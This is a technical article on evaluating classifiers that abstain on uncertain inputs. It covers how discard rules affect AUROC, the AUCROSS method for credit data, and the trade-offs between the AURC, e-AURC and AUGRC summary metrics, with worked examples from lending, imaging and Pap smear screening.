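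The first condition holds for positives with low enough scores, and the second for negatives with high enough scores. If these two ranges overlap, discarding the inputs in the overlapping band raises AUROC whatever their labels. A lender needs a rule that doesn't depend on labels because it does not know in advance who will default. At the lower end of the band, the share of positives with higher scores is roughly equal to AUROC. At the upper end, the share of all inputs with scores at or below that point is AUROC × (1 − prevalence). The band can be empty, as it is for the six borrowers.

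These formulas do not involve 0.5. GiveMe, a dataset about borrowers who get into financial distress within two years, has a positive rate of 6.7%, and a standard model reaches an AUROC of about 0.87 on it. These values put the upper end of the band at about the 81st percentile of the scores. If the average score matches the positive rate, the score at that percentile cannot be above 0.35, because the 19% of borrowers with scores at least that high would push the average above 6.7%. The whole band then lies below 0.35, while the top-class score starts discarding at 0.5.

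### The AUCROSS algorithm

Pugnana and Ruggieri's algorithm, AUCROSS, estimates the band from training data and adjusts its width to a target coverage.

1. Split the training data into five parts with the same class balance.
2. Score each part with a model trained on the other four, and pool the scores.
3. Compute the two ends of the band from the pooled scores and labels. Repeat this on two random halves of the data and combine the estimates to make them more stable.
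4. Find the median score in the band.
5. Take a range of scores around that median, wide enough to contain the share of inputs to be discarded.
6. Train the final model on all the training data, and discard new inputs whose scores fall in the range.

In a discard test, the corresponding uncertainty score is how close a case's rank is to the centre of the band. The theory determines this centre, and the user's target coverage determines how wide a range of ranks is discarded around it. If the target coverage is so low that this range is wider than the band, the guarantee no longer applies.

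### Results on loans

Pugnana and Ruggieri tested AUCROSS on nine datasets, six of them about credit, at target coverages from 99% to 75%. The table compares AUCROSS with discarding by top-class probability, using boosted decision trees for both. Each cell gives the result at 99% target coverage and then at 75%.

| Dataset | Share of positives | Accuracy, top-class rule | AUROC, top-class rule | AUROC, AUCROSS |
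|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 22.5% | 0.899, 0.963 | 0.984, 0.990 | 0.983, 0.992 |
| GiveMe | 6.7% | 0.942, 0.980 | 0.861, 0.738 | 0.868, 0.904 |
| UCICredit | 22.1% | 0.814, 0.872 | 0.772, 0.695 | 0.772, 0.809 |
| CSDS1 | 14.4% | 0.863, 0.904 | 0.675, 0.613 | 0.686, 0.706 |
| CSDS2 | 1.8% | 0.982, 0.986 | 0.585, 0.536 | 0.616, 0.635 |
| CSDS3 | 25.3% | 0.816, 0.884 | 0.850, 0.858 | 0.851, 0.887 |

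The top-class rule improved accuracy on all six datasets but lowered AUROC on four. On GiveMe, AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.738, far more than the standard deviation of about 0.01 across resampled test sets. On CSDS2 the standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.03, so the result there is weak evidence. Actual coverage sometimes missed the target. On CSDS1 the top-class rule kept only 68% of borrowers when the target was 75%. At a target of 80% it kept 73%, and its AUROC of 0.624 was still well below AUCROSS's 0.706.

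Nearly all of AUCROSS's gain comes from its choice of which scores to discard, as two hybrid methods show. One computed the AUROC band from a single validation set, without the five-part split, and also reached 0.904 on GiveMe. The other kept the five-part split but discarded by top-class probability, and fell to 0.734.

The top-class rule raised accuracy on GiveMe mainly by discarding positives. At 75% target coverage, it discarded a quarter of the borrowers but about three quarters of the positives, so positives made up only 2.1% of the borrowers it retained. Predicting "no distress" for all of them would be 97.9% accurate, and the model was 98.0% accurate. AUCROSS left the share of positives at 6.7%, and its accuracy rose only from 93.8% to 93.9%. An analyst who tested the AUCROSS ordering on accuracy alone would conclude that it was uninformative.

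The ECB's instructions deal with a similar problem. Banks exclude customers with outdated ratings from the validation sample, but must report how many of them defaulted.

Pugnana and Ruggieri link the falls in AUROC to class imbalance. Imbalance cannot be the whole explanation, because UCICredit and LendingClub have almost the same share of positives and their AUROCs moved in opposite directions. A more likely cause is where 0.5 falls in the ranking. If almost no borrowers score above 0.5, discarding the scores nearest to it removes the top of the ranking, where the model has separated defaulters best. LendingClub's AUROC of 0.98 suggests that many of its defaulters score above 0.5, so the same rule removes borrowers from the middle of the ranking.

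Neural networks trained to abstain did no better on imbalanced data. The most extreme case was a dataset of small photographs in which the task was to identify the 10% that showed cats. As target coverage fell from 99% to 75%, one such network's accuracy rose from 0.952 to 0.986, but its AUROC fell from 0.896 to 0.408, worse than a random order. AUCROSS also missed its target on this dataset, keeping 94.5% of the images instead of 75%, and its AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.870. On the credit datasets and a seventh table, of census data, it came within 0.008 of the best AUROC achievable by discarding any single range of scores.

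### Chest X-rays and search results

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, measured AUROC before and after discarding high-entropy predictions. Across four conditions in three image collections, AUROC rose in eight of the twelve cases. The largest fall was for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Discarding 43% of the predictions lowered AUROC from 73.3% to 68.0%, while F1 rose slightly from 0.14 to 0.15.

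Aperstein and colleagues attribute the falls in AUROC in the NIH collection to images that differ from the training data. The rejection rates support this explanation, since the thresholds were meant to discard at most 25% of predictions by default but discarded up to 46% there. However, the four falls, one of them in another collection, also occurred at the four highest rejection rates, all above 29%. A mismatch between entropy and AUROC would be clearest when many predictions are discarded, so the results fit both explanations. A full AUROC curve for each condition, shown with the share of positives, would help separate them.

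Because the metric compares pairs, another option is to abstain on pairs. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) does this for search results, where the model may abstain from ranking two documents by relevance. Abstaining by confidence or by margin improved performance, but abstaining by entropy did worse than abstaining at random on every dataset. Abstaining on pairs is of limited use to a lender because the same applicant can be in one accepted pair and one rejected pair, and the lender still has to decide whether to send that applicant's file to a loan officer.

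### When AUROC does not improve

A flat or falling AUROC curve can mean that the uncertainty score targets a different metric. For example, a hypothetical lender assigns a default probability of 0.4 to 200 of its 1,000 applicants, 0.1 to another 200, and 0.01 to the remaining 600. Each group defaults at exactly the predicted rate.

| Retained set | Error rate at a cutoff of 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
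| All 1,000 applicants | 10.6% | 0.87 |
| Without the 200 at 0.4 | 3.3% | 0.77 |
| Without the 200 at 0.1 | 10.8% | 0.88 |

The top-class score correctly ranks the group at 0.4 as having the most errors. The score gives as good an estimate of the error rate as these probabilities allow, but discarding by it lowers AUROC by 0.10. Discarding the group at 0.1 slightly raises both AUROC and the error rate. An analyst who saw only the falling AUROC would wrongly blame the model's uncertainty estimates.

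*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives some support to the view that the analyst should have chosen a metric that matches the score. It finds that the most sensible way to minimise the expected area under the loss curve is to sort inputs by total uncertainty computed from the same loss that the curve plots. A matched loss is the fair test if the only question is whether a score contains information about errors.

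The lender's application determines the metric, so the analyst should look for an uncertainty score that suits it rather than choose a metric that favors the score. If the lender needs a good order among the applicants it retains, a rule that lowers AUROC from 0.861 to 0.738 is a bad rule, even if it predicts errors well at a cutoff that nobody uses. The result on matched losses does not provide a suitable score for AUROC, because it applies only to losses defined for each input separately.

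AUROC isn't always the right metric for the application either. It summarises the ranking over all cutoffs, but a user with a fixed cutoff may care about only a small part of it. *TRUST* (2026) studies breast screening, where the aim is to dismiss some cases safely. On data from another source, its model had a similar AUROC to the baseline but was clearly better at dismissing cases.

Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, use separate rules for judging a model's ranking and for deciding about one patient. Their models give each patient a range of plausible risks. They judge the ranking by comparing the ranges of one positive and one negative case, and call the pair ambiguous if the ranges overlap. They abstain from a decision about a patient if that patient's range contains the cutoff.

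Under the second rule, a lender that refuses loans above a 10% default risk would send an applicant with a range of 8% to 13% to a loan officer. It would refuse an applicant with a range of 40% to 60% outright, although the top-class score would discard that applicant first.

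## Image classifiers compared by one number for the whole curve

A benchmark of many uncertainty scores on many datasets produces too many discard curves to compare by eye, so researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. DI is a poor choice because it depends only on the two ends of the curve. Researchers usually use an area under the curve, which can be defined in more than one way. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) ranked thirteen scores on six image datasets by two such areas. On five of the six datasets, the best three scores differed between the two areas. The areas differ mainly in how much they penalise errors that the model made with high confidence.

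The datasets contain house numbers, small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), wildlife pictures from camera traps, photographs in 13 broad categories, and microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The thirteen scores include the top-class probability, the entropy, several scores from dropout runs, and scores from networks trained to estimate their own confidence or to decline to answer.

### Four summary numbers

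Number the predictions from the most confident (rank 1) to the least confident (rank N), and let eⱼ be 1 if the prediction at rank j is wrong and 0 if it is right. The selective risk when the analyst retains the k most confident inputs is

Rₖ = (1/k)(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ).

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these risks over every possible k:

AURC = (1/N)(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N).

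The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average height of the discard curve when the analyst removes one input at a time. A lower AURC is better. For a random ranking, the expected AURC equals the classifier's error rate.

A classifier that makes many mistakes has a high AURC even with the oracle ranking. The excess area (e-AURC) corrects for this by subtracting the oracle's AURC. Rabanser and Papernot give the oracle's curve for a classifier with accuracy a. The oracle's selective accuracy is 1 up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c, because all the correct predictions have already been included. The area under the corresponding risk curve is 1 − a + a ln a, or about 0.005 for a classifier that is 90% accurate.

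The third number is the error-detection AUROC from the wildfire models. It compares the uncertainty of wrong predictions with that of correct ones, not the scores of defaulters with those of borrowers who repaid.

Traub and colleagues proposed a fourth number, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk is the number of errors in the retained set divided by the total number of inputs. If an analyst retains 500 of 1,000 inputs and the model misclassifies 10 of them, the selective risk is 2% and the generalized risk is 1%. AUGRC averages the generalized risk over every k, so it is the average rate of wrong predictions that the system accepts, which Traub and colleagues call silent failures.

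### How much one error counts

An error at rank j is in the retained set whenever k is at least j. Each time, it adds 1/k to the selective risk, so its total contribution to AURC is

(1/N)(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N).

AUGRC divides by N at every coverage, so the same error adds 1/N each of the N − j + 1 times it is retained. Its total contribution is (N − j + 1)/N². The table gives both contributions for N = 1,000, multiplied by 1,000 to make them easier to read.

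| Confidence rank of the error | Contribution to AURC | Contribution to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In a test set of 1,000 inputs, an error on the most confident input counts about 7,500 times as much as an error on the least confident one under AURC, and 1,000 times as much under AUGRC. The two measures weight the least confident errors almost identically because nearly all the inputs are retained by then. They differ on the most confident errors because AURC divides by the number of retained inputs, which is small at that end of the ranking. One error gives a selective risk of 10% when ten inputs are retained, but 0.1% when all 1,000 are.

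Most of the top error's contribution, 5.19 of the 7.49, comes from coverages of 10% or less, which few people would use. Averaging the selective risk only over coverages above 50% would give equal weight to every error in the more confident half of the ranking.

AURC's weights also average twice AUGRC's, so the raw columns exaggerate the difference between them. When AUGRC's weights are doubled to match, AURC gives more weight only to the most confident fifth of inputs.

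### Computing AUGRC from accuracy and AUROC

The contribution (N − j + 1)/N² contains a count of pairs. N − j + 1 is the number of inputs that are no more confident than the error, including the error itself. Some of those inputs are correct predictions, and each of them forms a misordered pair with the error. The others are errors. Adding up both kinds over all errors and dividing by N² gives, for large N,

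AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy and AUROC is the error-detection version. On a finite test set there is a small extra term, (1 − acc)/(2N).

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.85. The first term of AUGRC is 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0135, and the second is ½ × 0.01 = 0.005, so AUGRC is 0.0185. Averaged over all coverages, 1.85% of inputs are silent failures. With random scores, AUROC is 0.5 and AUGRC is 0.05. With the oracle ranking, the first term is zero and AUGRC is 0.005.

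AUGRC also has a simple interpretation in terms of two inputs drawn at random. The more confident of the two predictions is wrong if both are wrong, or if only one is wrong and it is the more confident. This happens with probability 0.01 + 2 × 0.0135 = 0.037 in the example, which is twice the AUGRC. (Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as this probability, but their formula gives half of it.)

The identity guarantees that AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. When two uncertainty scores belong to the same classifier, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC must rank them in the same order as AUROC and adds nothing to the comparison. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, makes this point and does not treat AUGRC as an independent check on its comparisons. The identity matched the area computed from the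 study's data to within 0.00001.

### Twenty predictions in three orders

No such formula exists for AURC, because two rankings can have the same accuracy and AUROC but different AURCs. Traub and colleagues show this with a toy example of three scores that each rank 20 predictions. The invented ranks below reproduce the pattern.

| Ranking | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | e-AURC | AUGRC |
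|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| B | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| C | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.088 |

Rankings A and B have the same accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC, but A's AURC is two and a half times B's. Ranking A puts three of its four errors at the very bottom, yet its AURC is barely better than the 0.20 expected from random discarding. Ranking C has lower accuracy and AUROC than A, yet its AURC and e-AURC are much better. Traub and colleagues regard this as a basic defect because they think a metric for comparing methods should never improve when both the classifier and its ranking get worse.

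Which classifier is better depends on the coverage, even though A has the worse AURC. A user who retains 12 of the 20 predictions gets one error with A and none with B. A user who retains 17 gets one error with A and four with B. The two curves cross, and any single number has to compare them by giving some coverages more influence than others. AUGRC gives A and B the same score, which helps neither of these users choose. It is still more sensible than AURC for someone who expects to retain most of the inputs.

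### Changed rankings on the image datasets

The same reversal occurs with real photographs. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy of a dropout network with a score from DeepGamblers, a method that trains a network with an extra option to decline. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC because DeepGamblers made a few confident errors. Only four of its 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of its predictions, but those four produced sharp peaks in its risk curve.

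Traub and colleagues examined the most confident errors of both methods and found that the dataset's labels for those images were ambiguous or wrong. A confident prediction that disagrees with a bad label may well be right, so AURC can penalise a model most heavily for mistakes in the dataset. With 10,000 test images, one such image at the top of the ranking counts as much as about 14 errors in the middle or 190 errors at rank 9,500. Under AUGRC, it counts as much as two errors in the middle or 20 at rank 9,500. Anyone who reports AURC should therefore look at the ten or twenty most confident errors, which takes only a few minutes.

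The benchmark provides good evidence that the choice of area changes the winners, though not as strong as the count of five datasets out of six suggests. That count comes from ranks averaged over 500 resampled versions of each test set, which guards against flukes in the test data. Traub and colleagues also list the ranks on the original test sets, where the top three scores are the same under both areas for the wildlife, tissue and CIFAR-100 images and differ for the other three datasets.

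Ranks can also make tiny differences look large. On the photographs in 13 broad categories, the top-class probability averaged over dropout runs ranked third by AURC and seventh by AUGRC. Its AUGRC was 0.00689, while the ordinary top-class probability ranked fourth with 0.00686, a difference of three silent failures per 100,000 inputs. On the wildlife images, the gaps were large enough to matter, with AUGRC ranging from 0.043 for the best score to 0.082 for the worst. No method beat the ordinary top-class probability in every experiment, which agrees with that baseline's strong results in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues.

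### The case for counting confident errors more

AURC remains in use. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) considered AUGRC but chose e-AURC as their main measure of ranking. They study software that decides whether an Android app is malicious and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Because a confident error never reaches an analyst, however strict the threshold, they want a metric that penalises it heavily.

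This is a reasonable preference, and it turns the main objection to AURC into an argument for it. But the heaviest weights only reflect real harm if the system might accept very few predictions. The simulated deployment by Herzog and colleagues aims to send about 12% of apps to analysts and accept the model's predictions for the rest. At that coverage, an error at rank 1 does as much harm as any other accepted error. AURC penalizes it more because AURC also averages over much lower coverages, which the simulation never uses. A metric restricted to the coverages that the deployment might use would fit their purpose better. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases like this, and AURC can be restricted in the same way.

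Their overall results differed little between e-AURC and AUGRC, whose rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91. If this figure covers the sixteen confidence measures in their main comparison, a typical measure moved by about two places. The top-ranked measure could still change, as it could in the image benchmark.

When the loss only counts right and wrong answers, neither area reflects how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) therefore gives each question put to a language model its own penalty for a wrong answer.

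### AURC as an estimate

The AURC of a test set is an estimate of the AURC over all inputs that the classifier could meet. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what this population value is and how well a sample estimates it. As N grows, the sum 1/j + … + 1/N approaches ln(N/j). An input that is more confident than a share G of the population therefore has a weight of

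−ln(1 − G).

The weight is 0.69 at the median, 4.6 at the 99th percentile and 9.2 at the 99.99th, and it has no upper limit. Its average over the population is 1. AURC is thus an average loss that gives confident predictions more weight than uncertain ones. This holds for any loss, including cross-entropy.

In a finite sample, the analyst knows only an input's rank among the tested inputs, so the weight is the sum from the derivation above. With eight inputs, the largest possible weight is 2.7. Small samples therefore give the most confident inputs too little weight and, because the weights must average 1, give less confident inputs too much. Zhou and colleagues found this bias and showed that it shrinks as the sample grows.

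Errors on the most confident inputs affect AURC the most, but their weights are the hardest to estimate. With n inputs, the mean squared error of a weight is roughly G/(n(1 − G) + 1). For 1,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.03 at the median confidence and 0.3 at the 99th percentile.

The estimate still converges to the population value. Zhou and colleagues proved a rate of √(ln n / n), provided the loss has a finite mean square. An ordinary average converges slightly faster, at 1/√n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 inputs divides the error of an ordinary average by 10 and the bound on AURC's error by 7.7.

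They checked the theory by dividing the test sets of three image collections and a set of Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024. Two estimators approached the value for the full test set as the batches grew. One uses the exact sums, and the other replaces each sum with −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)), where r is the rank counted from the least confident input. An older approximation called SELE, from *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, tended to stay too low, and doubling it tended to make it too high. The estimates varied more with cross-entropy than with a simple count of errors.

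The size of the test set matters when comparing published AURCs. On 200 images, one uncertainty score may look better than another only because the other ranked a single confident error as slightly less uncertain. Resampling the test set, as Traub and colleagues did, shows how much of the difference could be due to such cases.

### Training a model on the area

Because AURC is a weighted average of ordinary losses, a network can train on it directly. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers for 30 passes through the training data, computing the weights within batches of 128 images. This lowered AURC by about 5% to 13% on CIFAR-10 and 1% to 5% on CIFAR-100, compared with fine-tuning on cross-entropy. Training on SELE gave similar gains, so a biased estimate of the area can still be a useful training objective.

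A lower AURC does not show whether the fine-tuned networks made fewer errors or ranked them better. In a later paper, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers trained ten combinations of network and image dataset with several losses. Compared with cross-entropy, training on AURC lowered accuracy in eight of the ten combinations, by 0.9 to 3 percentage points. It also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in eight of the ten.

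The weights are a plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy. A network's most confident predictions are mostly correct already, so AURC concentrates much of the training on examples from which the network can learn little more. The later paper describes the order among highly confident examples as mostly not very meaningful. In its alternative loss, the weight stops rising once confidence reaches a chosen threshold, so all examples above it count equally. Calibration was better than with cross-entropy in all ten combinations, but accuracy was still lower in seven.

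Similar weights are now used to train language models. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward a correct answer by its AURC weight and penalise a wrong answer by the same amount. Plain AURC was awkward for this purpose because it penalises errors but does not reward correct answers.

### A better classifier or a better ranking?

The area under the curve alone cannot show whether the uncertainty scores are informative, because higher accuracy lowers the whole curve. All four classifiers below have an AUGRC of 0.0185.

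| Accuracy | Error-detection AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.850 | 0.943 |
| 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 0.930 | 0.753 |
| 0.963 | 0.500 |

The last classifier's uncertainty scores are worthless, and its AUGRC matches the others' only because it makes so few errors. A low error rate also lowers AURC, which equals the error rate when the scores are random, so a classifier that is 98% accurate gets an AURC of 0.02 even with random scores.

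Even after the oracle's area is subtracted, the resulting e-AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy. For a random ranking it is −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. This gives 0.095 for a classifier that is 90% accurate and 0.010 for one that is 99% accurate, although the two rankings are equally uninformative. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and report e-AURC together with F1 on the full data. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which identifies molecules from mass spectra, uses a relative AURC that is 0 for the oracle and 1 for random rejection. This puts classifiers of different accuracy on a common scale, but it still weights confident errors heavily.

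AUROC has the opposite weakness, because a worse classifier can have a higher AUROC. Suppose a classifier makes five errors on 100 inputs and has an AUROC of 0.80. A second classifier makes the same predictions and ranks the inputs by uncertainty in the same order, except that it also gets the five most uncertain inputs wrong. Because the added errors have the highest uncertainty, the AUROC rises to 0.92, even though the second classifier is never right where the first is wrong. AUGRC correctly gets slightly worse, rising from 0.0110 to 0.0125.

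A perfect classifier scores worse than a less accurate one on some of these areas. One proposed curve plots F1 against coverage, treating correct predictions as the positive class. At a coverage of 0.5, a perfect classifier has a recall of one half, because half of its correct predictions are rejected, so its F1 is 0.67. A classifier that is right half the time and ranks its errors perfectly has an F1 of 1 at the same coverage. Traub and colleagues calculated that, with perfect rankings, the area under this curve is largest at an accuracy of about 56% and falls as accuracy rises further.

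The method used to score uncertainty can also change a classifier's accuracy. Averaging over dropout runs changes some of the predictions as well as the uncertainties, and a network trained to decline is a different classifier from an ordinary one. Several of the thirteen scores in the benchmark therefore come from classifiers with different accuracies. When dropout gets a lower AUGRC than the top-class probability of a single network, part of the improvement may come from the averaged predictions.

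The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty ranks its errors. An analyst can separate the two by reporting accuracy and error-detection AUROC beside the area. Users who plan to discard a particular fraction of images also need the selective risk at a few fixed coverages, because they can't work it out from the area. Gogulapati reports error-detection AUROC, AURC and the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

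## Cervical smear referral with small retained sets

One confident error can dominate the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), especially when the test set is small. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) had only 917 images to study a system that classifies cells when its uncertainty is low and refers the rest to a specialist. Averaging two networks halved the AURC and quadrupled the share of images the system could accept before its first error. Sampling error makes both improvements less certain than they look.

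### Two classifiers for 917 cells

Each image in the Herlev dataset shows one cell from a Pap smear, the standard screening test for cervical cancer. The dataset has 675 abnormal cells and 242 normal ones, whereas most smears in a screening programme are normal. Albzour and Lam fine-tuned two small networks, Swin-Tiny and TinyViT-5M, which had been pretrained on everyday photographs.

They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into five parts and tests each part with networks trained on the other four. This gives every image one test prediction from each type of network. In each fold, they set aside 15% of the training images for temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constants averaged 0.655 and 0.587, both below 1, which means the networks had been underconfident. The ensemble averages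 the two networks' calibrated probabilities, and the top-class probability is the confidence.

| Measure | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 21 | 11 |
| Error rate at full coverage | 3.38% | 2.73% |
| Coverage reached before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| AURC, mean of the five folds (standard deviation) | 0.0045 (0.0018) | 0.0022 (0.0008) |
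| AURC, all folds pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |

The ensemble makes no errors up to 72.8% coverage, so its pooled AURC comes entirely from higher coverages. Its error rate averages about 0.7% over those higher coverages and reaches 2.73% when the system refers no cases.

The ensemble ranks its errors better than Swin-Tiny does but is worse calibrated. Albzour and Lam explain that averaging hurts calibration by pulling confidences towards the middle of the scale, but it also suppresses confident errors that only one network makes.

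The ensemble also missed four more abnormal cells than Swin-Tiny, and missing abnormal cells is the more dangerous kind of error in screening. This difference is too small to show which classifier is more sensitive. Even if the ensemble missed the same ten cells as Swin-Tiny plus four others, with two equally sensitive classifiers the same one would make all four of the extra errors one time in eight.

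### Why the pooled curve differs from the average of the folds

Swin-Tiny's pooled AURC is 60% higher than the average of its per-fold AURCs. An error at the same relative position in the ranking adds almost the same amount to either figure, so pooling must have moved some of the model's errors towards the confident end of the ranking.

Suppose two folds have 100 images each, with all confidences above 0.9 in one fold and below 0.9 in the other. Each fold has two errors, on the two images with the lowest confidence. The ranking within each fold is perfect, with an AURC of 0.0003 and no errors up to 98% coverage. In the pooled ranking, the errors from the higher-confidence fold are at ranks 99 and 100 out of 200. The pooled AURC is 0.0071, and the first error appears just above 49% coverage.

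Albzour and Lam attribute the difference in their results to using a separate temperature for each fold. The networks also differ between folds because they were trained on different images. Swin-Tiny's 18.3% comes from the pooled predictions, so it may be low partly because pooling mixes five confidence scales.

The same problem affects other metrics. Forman and Scholz warned in *Apples-to-apples in cross-validation studies* (2010) that papers calculated accuracy, F1 and AUROC from cross-validation in incompatible ways. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which classifies readers by their eye movements, measured the effect by shuffling the labels, so that a fair AUROC would average 0.5. The pooled AUROC for telling native from non-native readers averaged 0.41 with unbalanced folds. When the folds were balanced and AUROC was calculated separately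 for each one, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.51.

Averaging over folds has its own drawbacks. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) points out that the average AUROC is noisy on small datasets and that AUROC is undefined in a fold without positives. Averaging also gives every fold the same weight, regardless of size. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 90% accuracy on a fold of 10 cases and 80% on a fold of 90. The average of the folds is 85%, but the pooled accuracy is 81%.

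A good compromise for a discard test is to sort the images by confidence within each fold, discard the same fraction from each, and add up the errors and retained images across folds. This uses all 917 images without comparing confidences from different networks. Pooling the raw confidences makes more sense if a clinic plans to apply one fixed probability cutoff to any newly trained network, because differences in scale between networks would then cause real errors.

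### The range of the area

Albzour and Lam computed the area from a coverage of 1/n to 1, where n is the number of test images, and divided it by the width of that range. In a fold of 183 images, dividing by the width raises the area by only about 0.5%. Where the range starts matters far more, because the error rate for a single retained image is either 0% or 100%. If the most confident prediction in a fold were wrong, it would add about 0.03 to that fold's AURC, more than ten times the ensemble's average. If the area were computed only over coverages above 50%, the same error would add about 0.008.

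The ensemble makes no errors below 72.8% coverage, so averaging over only half the range would double its pooled AURC from 0.0020 to 0.0040. Published AURC values are comparable only if they cover the same range.

### How little fifty images can show

If n inputs remain and their true error rate is r, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(r(1 − r)/n).

The table applies this to a test set of 1,000 inputs, with r held at 4% to isolate the effect of sample size. The last column gives the highest true error rate still plausible at 95% confidence if the analyst finds no errors.

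| Discard fraction | Inputs retained | Standard error at a true rate of 4% | Upper limit after zero errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.6 points | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 0.9 points | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 1.4 points | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 2.8 points | 5.8% |

If the true error rate is 4%, a retained set of 50 inputs will contain no errors 13% of the time. A discard curve that ends at zero may therefore do so by chance.

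If a model makes no errors on n retained images, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is roughly 3/n. When the expected number of errors among those images is m, the probability of finding none is at most e^(−m), which is about 5% when m is 3. The limit also holds when the analyst chooses the coverage by looking for the first error, because an error-free run continues past the point where m reaches 3 at most 5% of the time. The true error rate could therefore be up to about 0.45% for the ensemble, which made no errors on 668 images, and up to about 1.8% for Swin-Tiny, which made none on 168. These limits assume independent errors.

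Coverage before the first error is still a poor way to compare classifiers, because it depends on one image. Swin-Tiny's most confident error contributes about 0.0018 to its pooled AURC, almost as much as all 25 of the ensemble's errors together. Coverage before the first error also tends to fall as the test set grows. If every image in the ensemble's most confident 72.8% had a 0.1% chance of error, a test set of this size would have no errors there about half the time, while one ten times as large would almost always have at least one.

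The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with small counts. For two errors in 50, it runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, while the Wilson interval, designed for proportions, runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested both by simulation. With fewer than 50 cases and a true proportion near 1, the textbook interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less, instead of the intended 95%. The Wilson and exact binomial intervals did much better.

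*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a more general limit, under which the probability that the error rate measured on n inputs is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 50 inputs, this gives a margin of 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin is so wide because the limit ignores that error rates near zero vary less.

Each of these intervals applies to a single point, so an analyst who inspects ten points and picks the best needs wider ones. *SIFT* (2026), which checks the written reasoning of language models, divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds and 95% confidence overall, zero errors in 50 are consistent with a true error rate of up to 10%.

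### Neighbouring points and finer steps

Discard curves often look smooth even when data are scarce, because neighbouring points share most of their inputs. If the losses are independent and equally variable, and the retained set shrinks from n₁ to n₂ inputs, the two mean losses have a correlation of √(n₂/n₁). This is 0.97 when the set shrinks from 1,000 inputs to 950, and 0.71 when it shrinks from 100 to 50. Swin-Tiny's most confident error is retained at every coverage from 18.3% upwards and raises the curve at each of them, so the curve's heights at 30%, 40% and 50% are not three separate pieces of evidence.

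Finer steps add points but no new data, and they can lower the monotonicity fraction (MF). When the loss only counts errors and the analyst removes one image at a time, removing a correct prediction raises the error rate as long as any error remains. In the ensemble's pooled ranking, the 249 least confident images include all 25 errors and 224 correct predictions. The error rate therefore rises at 224 of the 916 steps, for an MF of 0.76. With steps of a tenth, the MF is at least 8/9. The ranking is the same, but larger batches average out the correct predictions that lie between the errors.

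### Resampling the whole test

Bootstrapping estimates sampling error by drawing new test sets from the old one. For a discard test, the analyst should repeat the whole procedure each time:

1. Draw as many inputs as the test set contains, with replacement, keeping each input's loss, class and uncertainty score together.
2. Sort the drawn inputs again and apply the original discard fractions.
3. Recompute the error at each fraction, along with MF, DI or the area.
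4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results for each quantity.

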